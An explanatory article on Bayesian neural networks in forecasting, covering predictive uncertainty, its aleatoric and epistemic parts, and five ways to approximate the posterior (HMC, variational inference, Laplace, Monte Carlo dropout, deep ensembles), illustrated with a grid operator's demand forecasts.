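# Bayesian neural networks in forecasting: predictive uncertainty, calibration and decisions under risk

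## What a Bayesian neural network adds to a forecast

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas an ordinary network keeps one value for each weight. Its forecast is therefore a predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities of all the values the outcome might take, instead of a single best guess. Researchers developed practical versions in the early 1990s and have since tried them on electricity demand, weather, share prices and medical data, usually in the hope that people who know how uncertain a forecast is will act on it more sensibly.

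A grid operator needs a forecast of tomorrow's peak demand to decide how much spare generation to book. An ordinary neural network takes in the temperature forecast, the day of the week and recent load, and returns a single number, such as 2 gigawatts above today's peak. The operator also needs to know how far demand is likely to be from that forecast. A small reserve is enough if demand rarely differs from the forecast by more than half a gigawatt, but reckless if it often differs by 4 gigawatts, and the network could return the same number in both cases. A trader with a predicted return of 0.5% has the same problem, because the trade is an excellent bet if the typical error is 0.3% but only slightly more likely to make money than lose it if the typical error is 5%.

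A simple way to add uncertainty to a network's forecasts is to measure its past errors and put an error bar of that size around every new forecast. This works better than one might expect, and any more elaborate method ought to beat it. Its weakness is that the bar has the same width every day, so a heatwave hotter than anything in the training data gets the same bar as a mild April day, of which the data contain hundreds of examples.

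### From one set of weights to many

Let w be all the network's weights, x the inputs and y the outcome. Forecasting probabilities instead of single numbers starts with a likelihood, p(y | x, w), the probability of each outcome if the weights are w. The usual choice is a bell curve centred on the network's output μ(x, w), with variance σ² for the noise. With that likelihood, training by least squares finds the weights that make the observed data most probable, as Neal explains in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*. Conventional training therefore produces a single "optimal" weight vector.

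Many other weight vectors will have fitted the data nearly as well, though. They tend to agree with one another where data are plentiful and to part company elsewhere, and conventional training discards all of them but one. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, p(w), which states how plausible each weight vector is before any data come in. A common prior gives each weight a bell curve centred on zero. Bayes' theorem then combines prior and likelihood, with D standing for the training data:

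p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior over weights. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, to stop a network from fitting noise. MacKay shows in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* that this penalty acts as a Gaussian prior. Training with weight decay therefore finds a peak of a posterior but not the rest of the distribution.

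To forecast, one averages over the whole posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The posterior predictive integral averages the distributions that all possible weight vectors give for tomorrow's outcome, weighting each by the vector's posterior probability. In practice, one draws T weight vectors from the posterior, runs the network once with each, and averages the T resulting distributions. This average is generally wider than the distribution from the single best weight vector, because using a single vector ignores uncertainty about the weights.

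Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, because the denominator p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights and no formula exists for it. Every working Bayesian neural network therefore approximates the posterior, and the quality of its error bars depends heavily on which approximation it uses.

### Two sources of doubt

A forecast can miss for two different reasons. Demand may vary from one hot Thursday to the next because of factors that the inputs do not record. This aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the network's weights were exactly right. The weights may also be wrong because there were too few data to estimate them accurately. This epistemic uncertainty can, in principle, be reduced with more data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought the distinction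 into common use in deep learning and described epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data".

For a network that outputs a mean μ(x, w) and a noise variance σ²(x, w), the two kinds add up exactly. With averages and variances taken over the posterior,

Var(y | x, D) = E[σ²(x, w)] + Var[μ(x, w)]

By the law of total variance, the variance of a forecast y is E[σ²] + Var(μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of y for fixed weights, and E and Var are taken over the posterior. The first term is the average noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how much the mean varies with the weights, or epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) writes this out for Bayesian neural networks. The formula follows because the average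 of y² for fixed weights is σ² + μ². Averaging that over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves E[σ²] + E[μ²] − (E[μ])², and the last two terms together are the variance of μ.

Suppose the grid operator draws three networks from the posterior, and they forecast that demand will rise tomorrow by 1, 2 and 3 gigawatts, each with a noise variance of 4. The combined forecast is the average, 2 gigawatts. The aleatoric variance is the average noise variance, 4. The epistemic variance is the average squared distance of the three forecasts from 2, which is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The total variance is therefore 4.67, and the standard deviation is 2.16 gigawatts.

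When the heatwave arrives, the three networks have no data to make them agree, so they forecast −2, 2 and 6, with the same noise as before. The combined forecast is still 2.

| | Means of the three networks | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Standard deviation | Level that demand exceeds one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 2.16 | 5.6 |
| Heatwave | −2, 2, 6 | 4 | 10.67 | 3.83 | 8.1 |

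The middle network alone would put the reserve at 5.3 gigawatts on both days. Accounting for weight uncertainty adds about a quarter of a gigawatt on the ordinary day and nearly 3 gigawatts in the heatwave. Forecasters get most of the benefit of modelling weight uncertainty on days like the heatwave.

Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking the square root of the variances because standard deviations have the same units as the forecast. But only the variances add up, so 2 and 0.82 do not sum to 2.16. Kendall and Gal's formula divides the squared distances by T, which underestimates the epistemic variance on average when T is small, as it is here with three draws. Dividing by T − 1 would raise the epistemic variance to 1 and the total standard deviation to 2.24.

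The noise variance must also be estimated, since no dataset has a column for it. Kendall and Gal have the network output σ² alongside its forecast and train both on the loss (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ². A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a miss but increases the second term, so the network can't minimize the loss by predicting a large σ² everywhere. If squared misses on a certain kind of day average 4, the loss is lowest at σ² = 4. This estimate includes all the remaining error, whatever its cause. When a model is too rigid to follow the real pattern, the misfit also goes into σ², and *Position* (2025), a paper on the gaps in methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, shows that the aleatoric estimate then overstates the true noise.

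Whether 2.16 is the right width for the operator's forecast can be judged by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, judged without looking at the outcomes. A forecaster needs both, because someone who quotes the long-run spread of demand every day will be well calibrated but no help in a heatwave.

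### How firm the split is

The total variance is enough for booking tomorrow's reserve, but the split between its parts has shown some value for other choices, such as whether to pay for more data. Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on active learning, in which a program chooses which data points to collect next. They measured spread by entropy instead of variance, so the epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual networks' forecasts, a quantity known as mutual information. Over 150 rounds, repeated five times, they chose points either by this epistemic part or by total uncertainty, and compared the resulting models by log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better.

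On a problem whose noise varied with the input, the epistemic rule scored −1.79 and the total-uncertainty rule −1.92. The gap was wider on a simulated control task, at 1.18 against 0.57. On a third problem, with outcomes clustered around two separate values, the rules scored almost the same (−2.04 against −2.06) because total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places. These are toy problems, and the networks had two layers of 20 units, but the results fit the theory's prediction that choosing by total uncertainty leads the program to noisy regions where there is nothing more to learn.

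Epistemic uncertainty, as measured by mutual information, does not necessarily shrink with more data. Young (2026) gives a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and all the training data come from 0, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. At 1 the outcome equals a hidden bit, set by one fair coin flip. The outcome at 1 therefore has a full bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the mutual-information measure, because knowing the hidden bit would settle the outcome. No number of further observations at 0 will reduce this uncertainty, but a single observation at 1 removes it entirely.

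So the additional data has to be of the right kind. The grid operator's network, for example, may learn very little about heatwaves from ten more mild summers but a lot from one heatwave.

What counts as noise also depends on the model's inputs. If a large factory's shutdowns make demand erratic, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric for a network without the factory's schedule, but most of it disappears once someone adds the schedule to the inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, at least in its entropy form, and not a property of the data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) treats uncertainty as reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data, more features or a richer class of models.

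*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that several groups have found the two entropy-based estimates rise and fall together in practice. It also cites evidence that the epistemic estimate can shrink as networks get bigger, even though the training data are just as limited. A forecaster should probably trust the total more than either part.

How much the epistemic part matters depends on the amount of data. Kendall and Gal worked with images, where data are abundant, and concluded that modelling the noise was usually more effective than modelling epistemic uncertainty, because large datasets explain most of the epistemic uncertainty away. They added that noise estimates alone fail to flag inputs unlike the training data. Demand forecasters have much less data. Ten years of daily peaks come to about 3,650 examples, and the unusual days among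 them are the expensive ones.

### Origins

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, introduced the field's first widely used method. It approximates the posterior as a Gaussian around the best weights and uses that to calculate error bars on the network's output. Radford Neal thought the Gaussian too crude. In a 1992 technical report, *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, Neal drew samples from the posterior itself by simulating a physical system that moves through the space of weights. This method can approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as computing time allows.

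Neal tried the approach on a made-up robot arm problem with 200 training cases and a network of 16 hidden units. Averaging the last 250 sampled networks gave a test error of 0.00559, slightly lower than that of any conventional training run. The noise Neal had added accounts for about 0.005 of this error, so there was little room to do better. The sampled networks' predictions also varied more for inputs outside the training region, as they should. One run took about four hours on a computer of the time. Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), describes two difficulties that remain. The prior over weights has no obvious relation to anything people know about the problem, and the integral is very demanding to compute.

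MacKay used Bayesian neural networks to win an early forecasting competition, which the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers ran between December 1992 and April 1993. Entrants received a building's hourly energy use and weather data from September to December 1989, and had to predict its energy use over the next 54 days from the weather alone. The priors in MacKay's networks could switch off irrelevant inputs. His typical error for electricity was 10.3% of the average load, against 11.8% for the runner-up and 16.9% for the median entry.

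The method was only partly Bayesian. MacKay averaged a committee of networks to approximate the predictive integral, but he ranked the networks by their error on held-out data because the calculation meant to rank them proved troublesome. The predictions of the nine networks in the cooling-water committee differed visibly, but the contest did not score this spread because the organisers had not asked for error bars.

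Error bars on MacKay's electricity forecasts might have been interesting. The root-mean-square error was 28 kilowatts on the training data and 64.7 on the test period, and the forecasts were 8% too high on average. MacKay learned afterwards that the building was a university engineering centre in Texas. Its students had stayed away for a couple of weeks after the staff came back from the holidays, and the computer science department had moved out. A posterior over the network's weights, however well computed, would not have accounted for the department's move.

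### The claims that need testing

MacKay's victory was in point forecasting. The argument for using Bayesian neural networks in decisions depends on two further conditions. First, an approximate posterior, the only kind available, must give predictive distributions that are calibrated and no wider than necessary. Second, those distributions must lead to better actions when a decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected utility under them (the Bayes act).

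A crude approximation to the posterior may leave the operator too confident in a heatwave, when the Bayesian network's wider interval was supposed to help. Even a well-calibrated forecast may change nothing if the operator would have booked the same reserve anyway. The fair comparison is with a simpler method, such as a single network that outputs its own noise variance, or a point forecast with an interval based on last year's errors. On the ordinary day in the example, the Bayesian version differed from the single network by a quarter of a gigawatt of reserve. Whether that difference saves money depends on the costs of generation and blackouts, which the law of total variance does not cover.

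## Five ways to approximate the posterior

A network's exact posterior cannot be computed in practice because p(D), the denominator in Bayes' theorem, is an integral over too many weights. For a model with two parameters, a computer can approximate the integral by evaluating the integrand on a grid of values and adding up the results. With ten grid values per weight, a network of 50 weights needs 10⁵⁰ evaluations, and even a small demand-forecasting network has thousands of weights.

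Shortcuts exist for posteriors with a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, but a network's posterior is more complicated. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights going in and out of them, gives a different point in weight space but the same forecast. Neal's robot-arm network had 16 hidden units, which can go in any order, so each good solution has about 21 trillion exact copies. These copies are harmless because they all give the same forecast. The difficulty comes from solutions that give different forecasts away from the training data, since a forecaster wants to average over them.

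The numerator p(D | w) p(w) and its gradient are still easy to compute for any single weight vector w, and ordinary training already relies on both. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) explains that the usual loss with weight decay is minus the logarithm of the numerator, so weights with a low loss have a high posterior probability. All five methods work from this loss and its gradient. They differ in how much of the weight space they explore and in what they assume about the rest.

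### Sampling the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the method Neal brought to neural networks, treats the loss U(w) as a landscape and the weight vector as a particle sliding over it. Drawing one sample takes three steps:

1. Give the particle a random push, by drawing a momentum r for each weight from a bell curve with variance 1.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps of size ε. Each step changes the momentum by r ← r − (ε/2)∇U(w), moves the weights by w ← w + εr, and then changes the momentum by the same rule again.
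3. Compute the energy H = U(w) + |r|²/2 at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise record the old weights a second time.

The third step corrects the simulation's errors. It needs only the difference between two energies, and p(D) cancels out of that difference, so the forecaster never has to compute the intractable integral. If the simulation runs for long enough, the recorded weights are draws from the true posterior, whatever its shape. The forecaster stores them all and averages their forecasts.

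However, every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, computed these full gradients for a 20-layer image classifier with 40,960 training images, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. They let the particle travel for a simulated time of π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, which came to 0.70. Their step size was 0.00001, so each sample took 70,248 steps. Larger steps were not a solution, because a fiftyfold increase cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%. Three runs of 290 samples each took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training.

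Averaging the samples' predictions gave higher accuracy and log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, on both images and film reviews. The team also checked whether separate runs agreed by comparing the variance between runs with the variance within each. About 91% of the predicted probabilities for images and 98% for reviews met the usual threshold for agreement, but some individual weights missed it by a wide margin. The runs had therefore settled on different weights but mostly on the same forecasts.

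On images with added blur, noise and other corruptions, HMC did worse than every other method in the comparison, including a single ordinary network. The fault seems to lie more in the model and its prior than in the sampling, so this looks like a limit of weight uncertainty in general.

HMC is much easier to run for demand forecasting than for image classification. Izmailov and colleagues also tried it on five small regression problems, using a network with a single layer of 50 hidden units, and a single run of 90 samples usually beat the alternatives on both error and log-likelihood. For a network of that size, a gradient over 3,650 daily peaks should take about a millisecond, so a million steps would take about twenty minutes. A forecaster with a small network can probably run HMC, if only to check a faster approximation against it.

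Stochastic-gradient sampling is the cheaper relative. Its simplest version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data and adds noise of a matching size z√ε, with z from a standard bell curve:

w ← w − (ε/2)∇U(w) + z√ε

The method has no acceptance step, which makes it fast but biased, because nothing corrects the errors of the simulation and the random choice of batches adds noise. Izmailov and colleagues ran a chain this way for 10,000 passes through the data, about a six-thousandth of the computation HMC required, and produced 900 samples. The chain's forecasts were accurate but recognisably different from HMC's.

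Storage is the other problem, since 900 samples require storing 900 copies of the network. Sampling only some of the weights reduces the storage needed. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, sampled the first one or two layers of an image network and kept the other layers at their trained values.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The modeller picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Usually, each weight has a separate normal distribution with its own mean m and standard deviation s, and training adjusts each m and s instead of the weights.

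The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Computing the divergence from q to the posterior seems to require the posterior, but an identity gets around this:

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising the sum of the first two terms on the right lowers the third, the distance from q to the posterior, by the same amount. The first two terms together are called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because they can never exceed the logarithm of p(D), which statisticians call the evidence. The first term is higher when q favours weights that fit the data. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior, and it has a formula when both are Gaussian.

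The first term is an average over random weights, and we cannot directly differentiate a random draw with respect to the parameters of its distribution. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing each weight as w = m + s·z, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is now in z, which does not depend on m or s. If g is the gradient of the fitting loss with respect to the drawn weight, the gradient for m is g and the gradient for s is g·z, and ordinary training software can compute both. Each training step draws the z's, runs the network forwards and backwards, adds the gradient of the penalty, and updates m and s.

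The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one. Forecasting requires drawing T sets of weights and running the network once with each. Gillis and Trappenberg estimate that training takes about twice as much computation as for an ordinary network, while Daxberger and colleagues measured training times two to five times as long.

Separate bell curves cannot represent correlations between weights, so they are too narrow. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because the training days determine their difference much more precisely than their sum. For a Gaussian posterior, the best factorised fit gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The divergence heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so q becomes narrow enough to avoid those regions.

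Imagine further that the forecast on an ordinary day depends on the difference of the two weights, and in a heatwave on their sum.

| | True standard deviation from the weights | Factorised approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (difference) | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Heatwave (sum) | 1.95 | 0.62 |

The approximation gives both days the same error bar, roughly as the grid operator did by using last year's errors. The effect is less clear-cut in real networks, which have many more weights, but there are signs of it. Daxberger and colleagues tested how well various methods separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is guessing. For networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, factorised variational inference scored 88.7 and an ordinary network 92.1. Izmailov and colleagues found that forecasts from factorised variational inference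 were further from HMC's than an ensemble's were.

Variational methods also had a reputation for failing on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* with an optimiser called IVON. It keeps a running estimate of the loss's curvature and uses it to set a variance for each weight, with nearly the same amount of computation as Adam, the standard optimiser. The language model GPT-2 and several image networks, trained from scratch with IVON, performed at least as well as with Adam and had better predictive uncertainty.

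It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from averaging over weights. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tests IVON on networks trained in advance to make predictions for any new table of data. Over 170 classification datasets, the smallest network scored an average log predictive density (higher is better) of −0.4464 with its mean weights alone, −0.4558 with one random draw of the weights, and −0.4489 with an average of 64 draws. Accuracy was 80.7% with both the mean weights and 64 draws, so averaging took 64 times the computation without improving either measure. Such networks typically train on vast amounts of synthetic data, which may leave little weight uncertainty to average over. A forecaster with ten years of demand data might see more benefit. Comparing the averaged forecast with the mean-weight forecast is easy, and worth doing before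 committing to the extra runs.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, MacKay's method of 1992, starts from a network that somebody has already trained. The width of its bell curve around the trained weights, w*, depends on how sharply the loss curves there:

p(w | D) ≈ N(w*, H⁻¹), where H = I/γ² − Σₙ ∇² log p(yₙ | xₙ, w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It is the sum of a term from the prior, which has variance γ², and the curvature from each training example. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data constrain that weight tightly and its variance is small. If the loss is nearly flat, the variance is large and approaches that of the prior.

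The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries, or about four terabytes. Practical versions all reduce its size. The crudest keeps only the diagonal, which ignores correlations between weights, as factorised variational inference does. Daxberger and colleagues found that it performed significantly worse. Kronecker factoring is a better compromise that approximates each layer's block by the Kronecker product of two small matrices. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) states that, for a layer connecting D units to G units, memory then grows with D² + G² instead of D²G². With 1,000 units on each side, that is two million entries instead of a trillion.

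The cheapest version treats only the last layer as uncertain and keeps all the others fixed. The network up to that point becomes a machine for turning inputs into features, φ(x), and the last layer is a linear regression on them. In a regression with constant noise σ², the variance of the forecast is then

φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x) + σ²

This takes one run of the network and one matrix product, with no sampling.

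To see how the formula works, suppose there is a single feature, the noise variance is 4, the prior variance is 1, and the data are 100 days on which the feature was 1. Then H = 1 + 100/4 = 26, and the weight's posterior variance is 1/26, or 0.038. The forecast's standard deviation is 2.01 for another day with a feature of 1. For a heatwave with a feature of 10, which is far from the data, it rises to 2.80, as it should.

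But the predictive distribution widens only if the feature value grows. Many networks use hidden units whose output cannot exceed 1, and in such a network the heatwave may produce the same last-layer features as a warm afternoon. The standard deviation would then be 2.01 again. As Gillis and Trappenberg also point out, the last-layer version leaves out all uncertainty about the features themselves.

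Daxberger and colleagues nevertheless recommend the last-layer version as the default. Treating every weight as uncertain tended to make the network underfit, so the last-layer version usually performed better, and it also needed less computation. In their timings, it took negligibly longer to train and predict than an ordinary network.

Their results on unfamiliar pictures are more mixed than the recommendation suggests. An ordinary network's average confidence on such pictures was 76%, compared with 69% for last-layer Laplace and 65% for an ensemble. But Laplace scored only 92.2 at telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, against 92.1 for the ordinary network and 94.0 for the ensemble. Laplace had apparently made the network less confident about nearly all pictures, familiar or not. On datasets with realistic shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals, Laplace was much better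 calibrated than the ordinary network but only competitive with temperature scaling, which rescales all of a classifier's confidences by a single number. Because temperature scaling is simpler, it is the baseline to beat, at least in classification.

Two further weaknesses come with the bell curve. It describes the neighbourhood of one solution and none of the others. Its width also depends on the prior variance γ², particularly when data are scarce, so somebody has to tune γ². One can do this on held-out data or by maximising an approximation to p(D) that the method supplies:

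log p(D) ≈ −U(w*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

Here d is the number of weights. This calculation is appealing because it requires no held-out data, although MacKay had trouble with this kind of calculation in the energy competition.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common way to prevent overfitting. During training, each hidden unit is switched off at random with some probability, often between 0.1 and 0.5, separately for every example. Normally one switches dropout off to make forecasts. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The whole procedure is:

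1. Train one network with dropout and weight decay, as usual.
2. For a new input, run the network T times, with a fresh random set of units switched off each time.
3. Use the average of the T outputs as the forecast, and their variance plus a constant noise variance as the predictive variance.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra storage or training time, and its T forward passes can run in parallel. It is hard to think of an easier way to get an error bar from a network that already uses dropout, which largely explains the method's popularity. Recurrent forecasters need a modified version.

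The Bayesian justification is that ordinary dropout training is a form of variational inference. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so dropout defines a distribution q(w) in which each column is zero with the dropout probability and otherwise equals its trained value. Gal and Ghahramani show that the usual dropout loss with weight decay approximates the negative ELBO for this q, with a deep Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) as the underlying model.

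"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" illustrates the method with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the data, a network with dropout turned off for prediction, as is usual, predicted an absurd value with full confidence. With dropout left on, the same network still predicted an absurd value, but with a wide band around it. A second network, with a different type of hidden unit, had a band so narrow that the paper draws it at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. The width of the band thus depends a good deal on design choices unrelated to the data, such as the type of hidden unit.

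Ian Osband raised the main objection in 2016, which is that the user sets the dropout rate and the data do not change it. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) formalised this as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dropout training minimises the average loss per example, so copying every row of the dataset leaves the best weights and the spread of the outputs unchanged. A true posterior would narrow, because the copies would count as new evidence.

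Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked through the simplest possible case, a network that adds up K weights, each dropped with probability p, to predict a number whose average in the data is ȳ. With the best weights, the variance of the output is

K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

which for large K is close to ȳ² p / (K(1 − p)). The formula contains the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the number to predict. It contains neither the number of observations nor their spread.

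They checked this with K = 500 and 3,200 observations averaging 10. The formula gives a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. When the observations had a standard deviation of 1, the trained networks came close to these values, at 0.058 and 0.214. The ordinary statistical variance of the average of those observations is 1/3,200, or 0.0003, so dropout overstated it more than a hundredfold. When the observations had a standard deviation of 10, the correct variance was 0.031. Dropout at a rate of 0.2 gave 0.076, which was much closer, but by luck.

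The dependence on ȳ is awkward for forecasters. In this simple network, predicting total demand of 40 gigawatts would give twenty times the standard deviation of predicting a rise of 2 gigawatts, though the operator's uncertainty about tomorrow is the same either way. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same scaling in a larger non-linear network. They also found that a constant term in the last layer could remove the spread. When trained on noisy data with a constant average, the network set its weights to zero and used only the constant to make its prediction, which dropout doesn't affect.

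Some later work has tried to mend the approximation and some has questioned whether it is one:

- *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) traces the failure to narrow to the fixed dropout rate and fixed variances in q, and adds that the rate then needs expensive tuning.
- *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) observes that q has many separate peaks by construction, even where the true posterior has one.
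- Osband and colleagues mention concrete dropout, which learns the rate from the data. It improves the approximation as data grow but carries no guarantee about how fast, or how close it gets.
- *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that dropout squeezed estimates of epistemic uncertainty into a narrow range, adequate for ranking inputs but not for saying how uncertain each one was.

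The objection is limited, though, because Osband's lemma concerns copies of old examples. New examples carry new information, and training on them can lead a deep network to weights whose output depends less on which units are off. Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of their data, and measured epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set. With dropout, it usually fell steadily as the training set grew, along a power law, much as it did with ensembles and sampling. But it rose with more data in one of their experiments, which combined dropout with a training method that seeks out flat regions of the loss. The spread therefore usually shrinks with more data, but it need not, and it has no particular reason to shrink at the right rate. A forecaster who uses it should tune the dropout rate on held-out data and treat the result as a score rather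 than a standard deviation.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of M networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). For regression, each network outputs a mean and a noise variance. It is trained to maximize the log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The networks' outputs are then combined into a forecast using the law of total variance, as in the example of the grid operator's three networks.

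An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much computation for training and forecasting as a single network, and M times as much storage. Five networks is a common choice, and Gillis and Trappenberg report little gain from adding more. They describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard for calibration, accuracy and detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they note that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

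Whether deep ensembles are a Bayesian method has been disputed from the start. Their inventors offered them as a non-Bayesian alternative, but Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that they approximate the Bayesian average better than most methods called Bayesian. They reasoned that the average needs solutions that fit the data well and disagree elsewhere, and that networks trained from different random starts tend to reach such solutions, while a Gaussian around one solution mostly gives near-copies of it. The HMC experiments gave this view some support. The ensemble's forecasts were still noticeably different from HMC's, but they were about as close as those of stochastic-gradient sampling and closer than those of variational inference.

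The case against ensembles is that they weight every network equally, although how often training reaches a solution is not the same as that solution's posterior probability. Each network is also a single point, so the ensemble leaves out the spread around it. Nothing makes the networks disagree where there are no data, either. Osband and colleagues give the example of a learning program that has only ever received rewards of zero. Every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, and the networks would then agree even about situations the program has never encountered.

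Their remedy is to add a second, random network to each member and never train it. The trainable part learns to cancel the random part wherever there are data. Elsewhere the random parts remain, so the members disagree. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this gives exact draws from the posterior, provided each member also trains on outcomes with fresh noise added. This guarantee is much stronger than that of plain ensembles, and the method adds very little computation because the random network needs no training.

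Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offered an explanation of deep ensembles that doesn't use a posterior. They began with the bootstrap, which refits a model on many randomly reweighted versions of the data and measures how much the fits vary. They proved that epistemic uncertainty measured this way (as mutual information) matches the Bayesian quantity as the dataset grows, if the model is correctly specified and its parameters are identifiable. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed used in training. A deep ensemble, whose members differ only in their seeds, should capture the seed part and miss the reweighting part.

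Measuring the data part and the seed part required training an ensemble on every reweighted dataset, usually 25 ensembles of 25 networks. The first column of figures shows the size of the data part and the second shows the ensemble's estimate, both relative to the seed part.

| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ seed part | Ensemble ÷ seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
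| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The seed part was larger in all four tasks, and the ensembles captured most of it. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they approximate the dominant part of a sound estimate. The ratios imply that an ensemble captures nearly 90% of the total on the small photographs but only about half on the skin lesions. The lesion dataset is the closest in size to a demand forecaster's 3,650 days, so an ensemble's error bars may leave out much of the uncertainty in demand forecasts. Training each member on a reweighted copy of the data is an obvious precaution and adds no computation.

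If a model's parameters were identifiable and training found the best ones, every seed would lead to the same forecasts and the seed part of the uncertainty would be zero. But the experiments found that the seed part dominates. The networks are therefore far from meeting the theorem's conditions, and the theorem is little help in judging whether their total uncertainty is the Bayesian one. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions are tenuous for deep networks. The measurement is still useful because it shows that ensembles capture the variation due to randomness in training well, but capture the variation due to the choice of sample poorly.

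### Large networks

Small forecasting networks can use any of the five methods, and a forecaster who can train one network in ten minutes has little reason not to train an ensemble of five. Fewer methods are practical for networks with hundreds of millions of weights. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) lists the usual drawbacks of ensembles at that scale: storage, memory use on small devices, repeated training and slower forecasts. Some variants need less computation because their members share most of their weights, but this tends to remove the differences between members that make an ensemble useful. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that the members of one popular variant, BatchEnsemble, give nearly identical outputs.

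That leaves variational training and the Laplace approximation as the main candidates grounded in Bayesian inference. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes stochastic variational inference as the standard variational approach for large Bayesian networks because it runs well on ordinary graphics processors and software. IVON has since reduced the computation needed for training to nearly that of an ordinary network. Last-layer Laplace is even easier to use because it works on a model that someone else has trained. Dropout remains an option for networks that already use it.

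A posterior approximation that takes little compute can still be uninformative. Rosso and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to Phi-2, a pretrained language model, covering only the small set of weights they adjusted for two new tasks. The uncertainty estimates stayed flat however much of the new data they used, which they attributed to the enormous amount of data in the original training. A forecaster who adapts a large pretrained model to local demand could likewise get an epistemic uncertainty estimate that hardly responds to local data.

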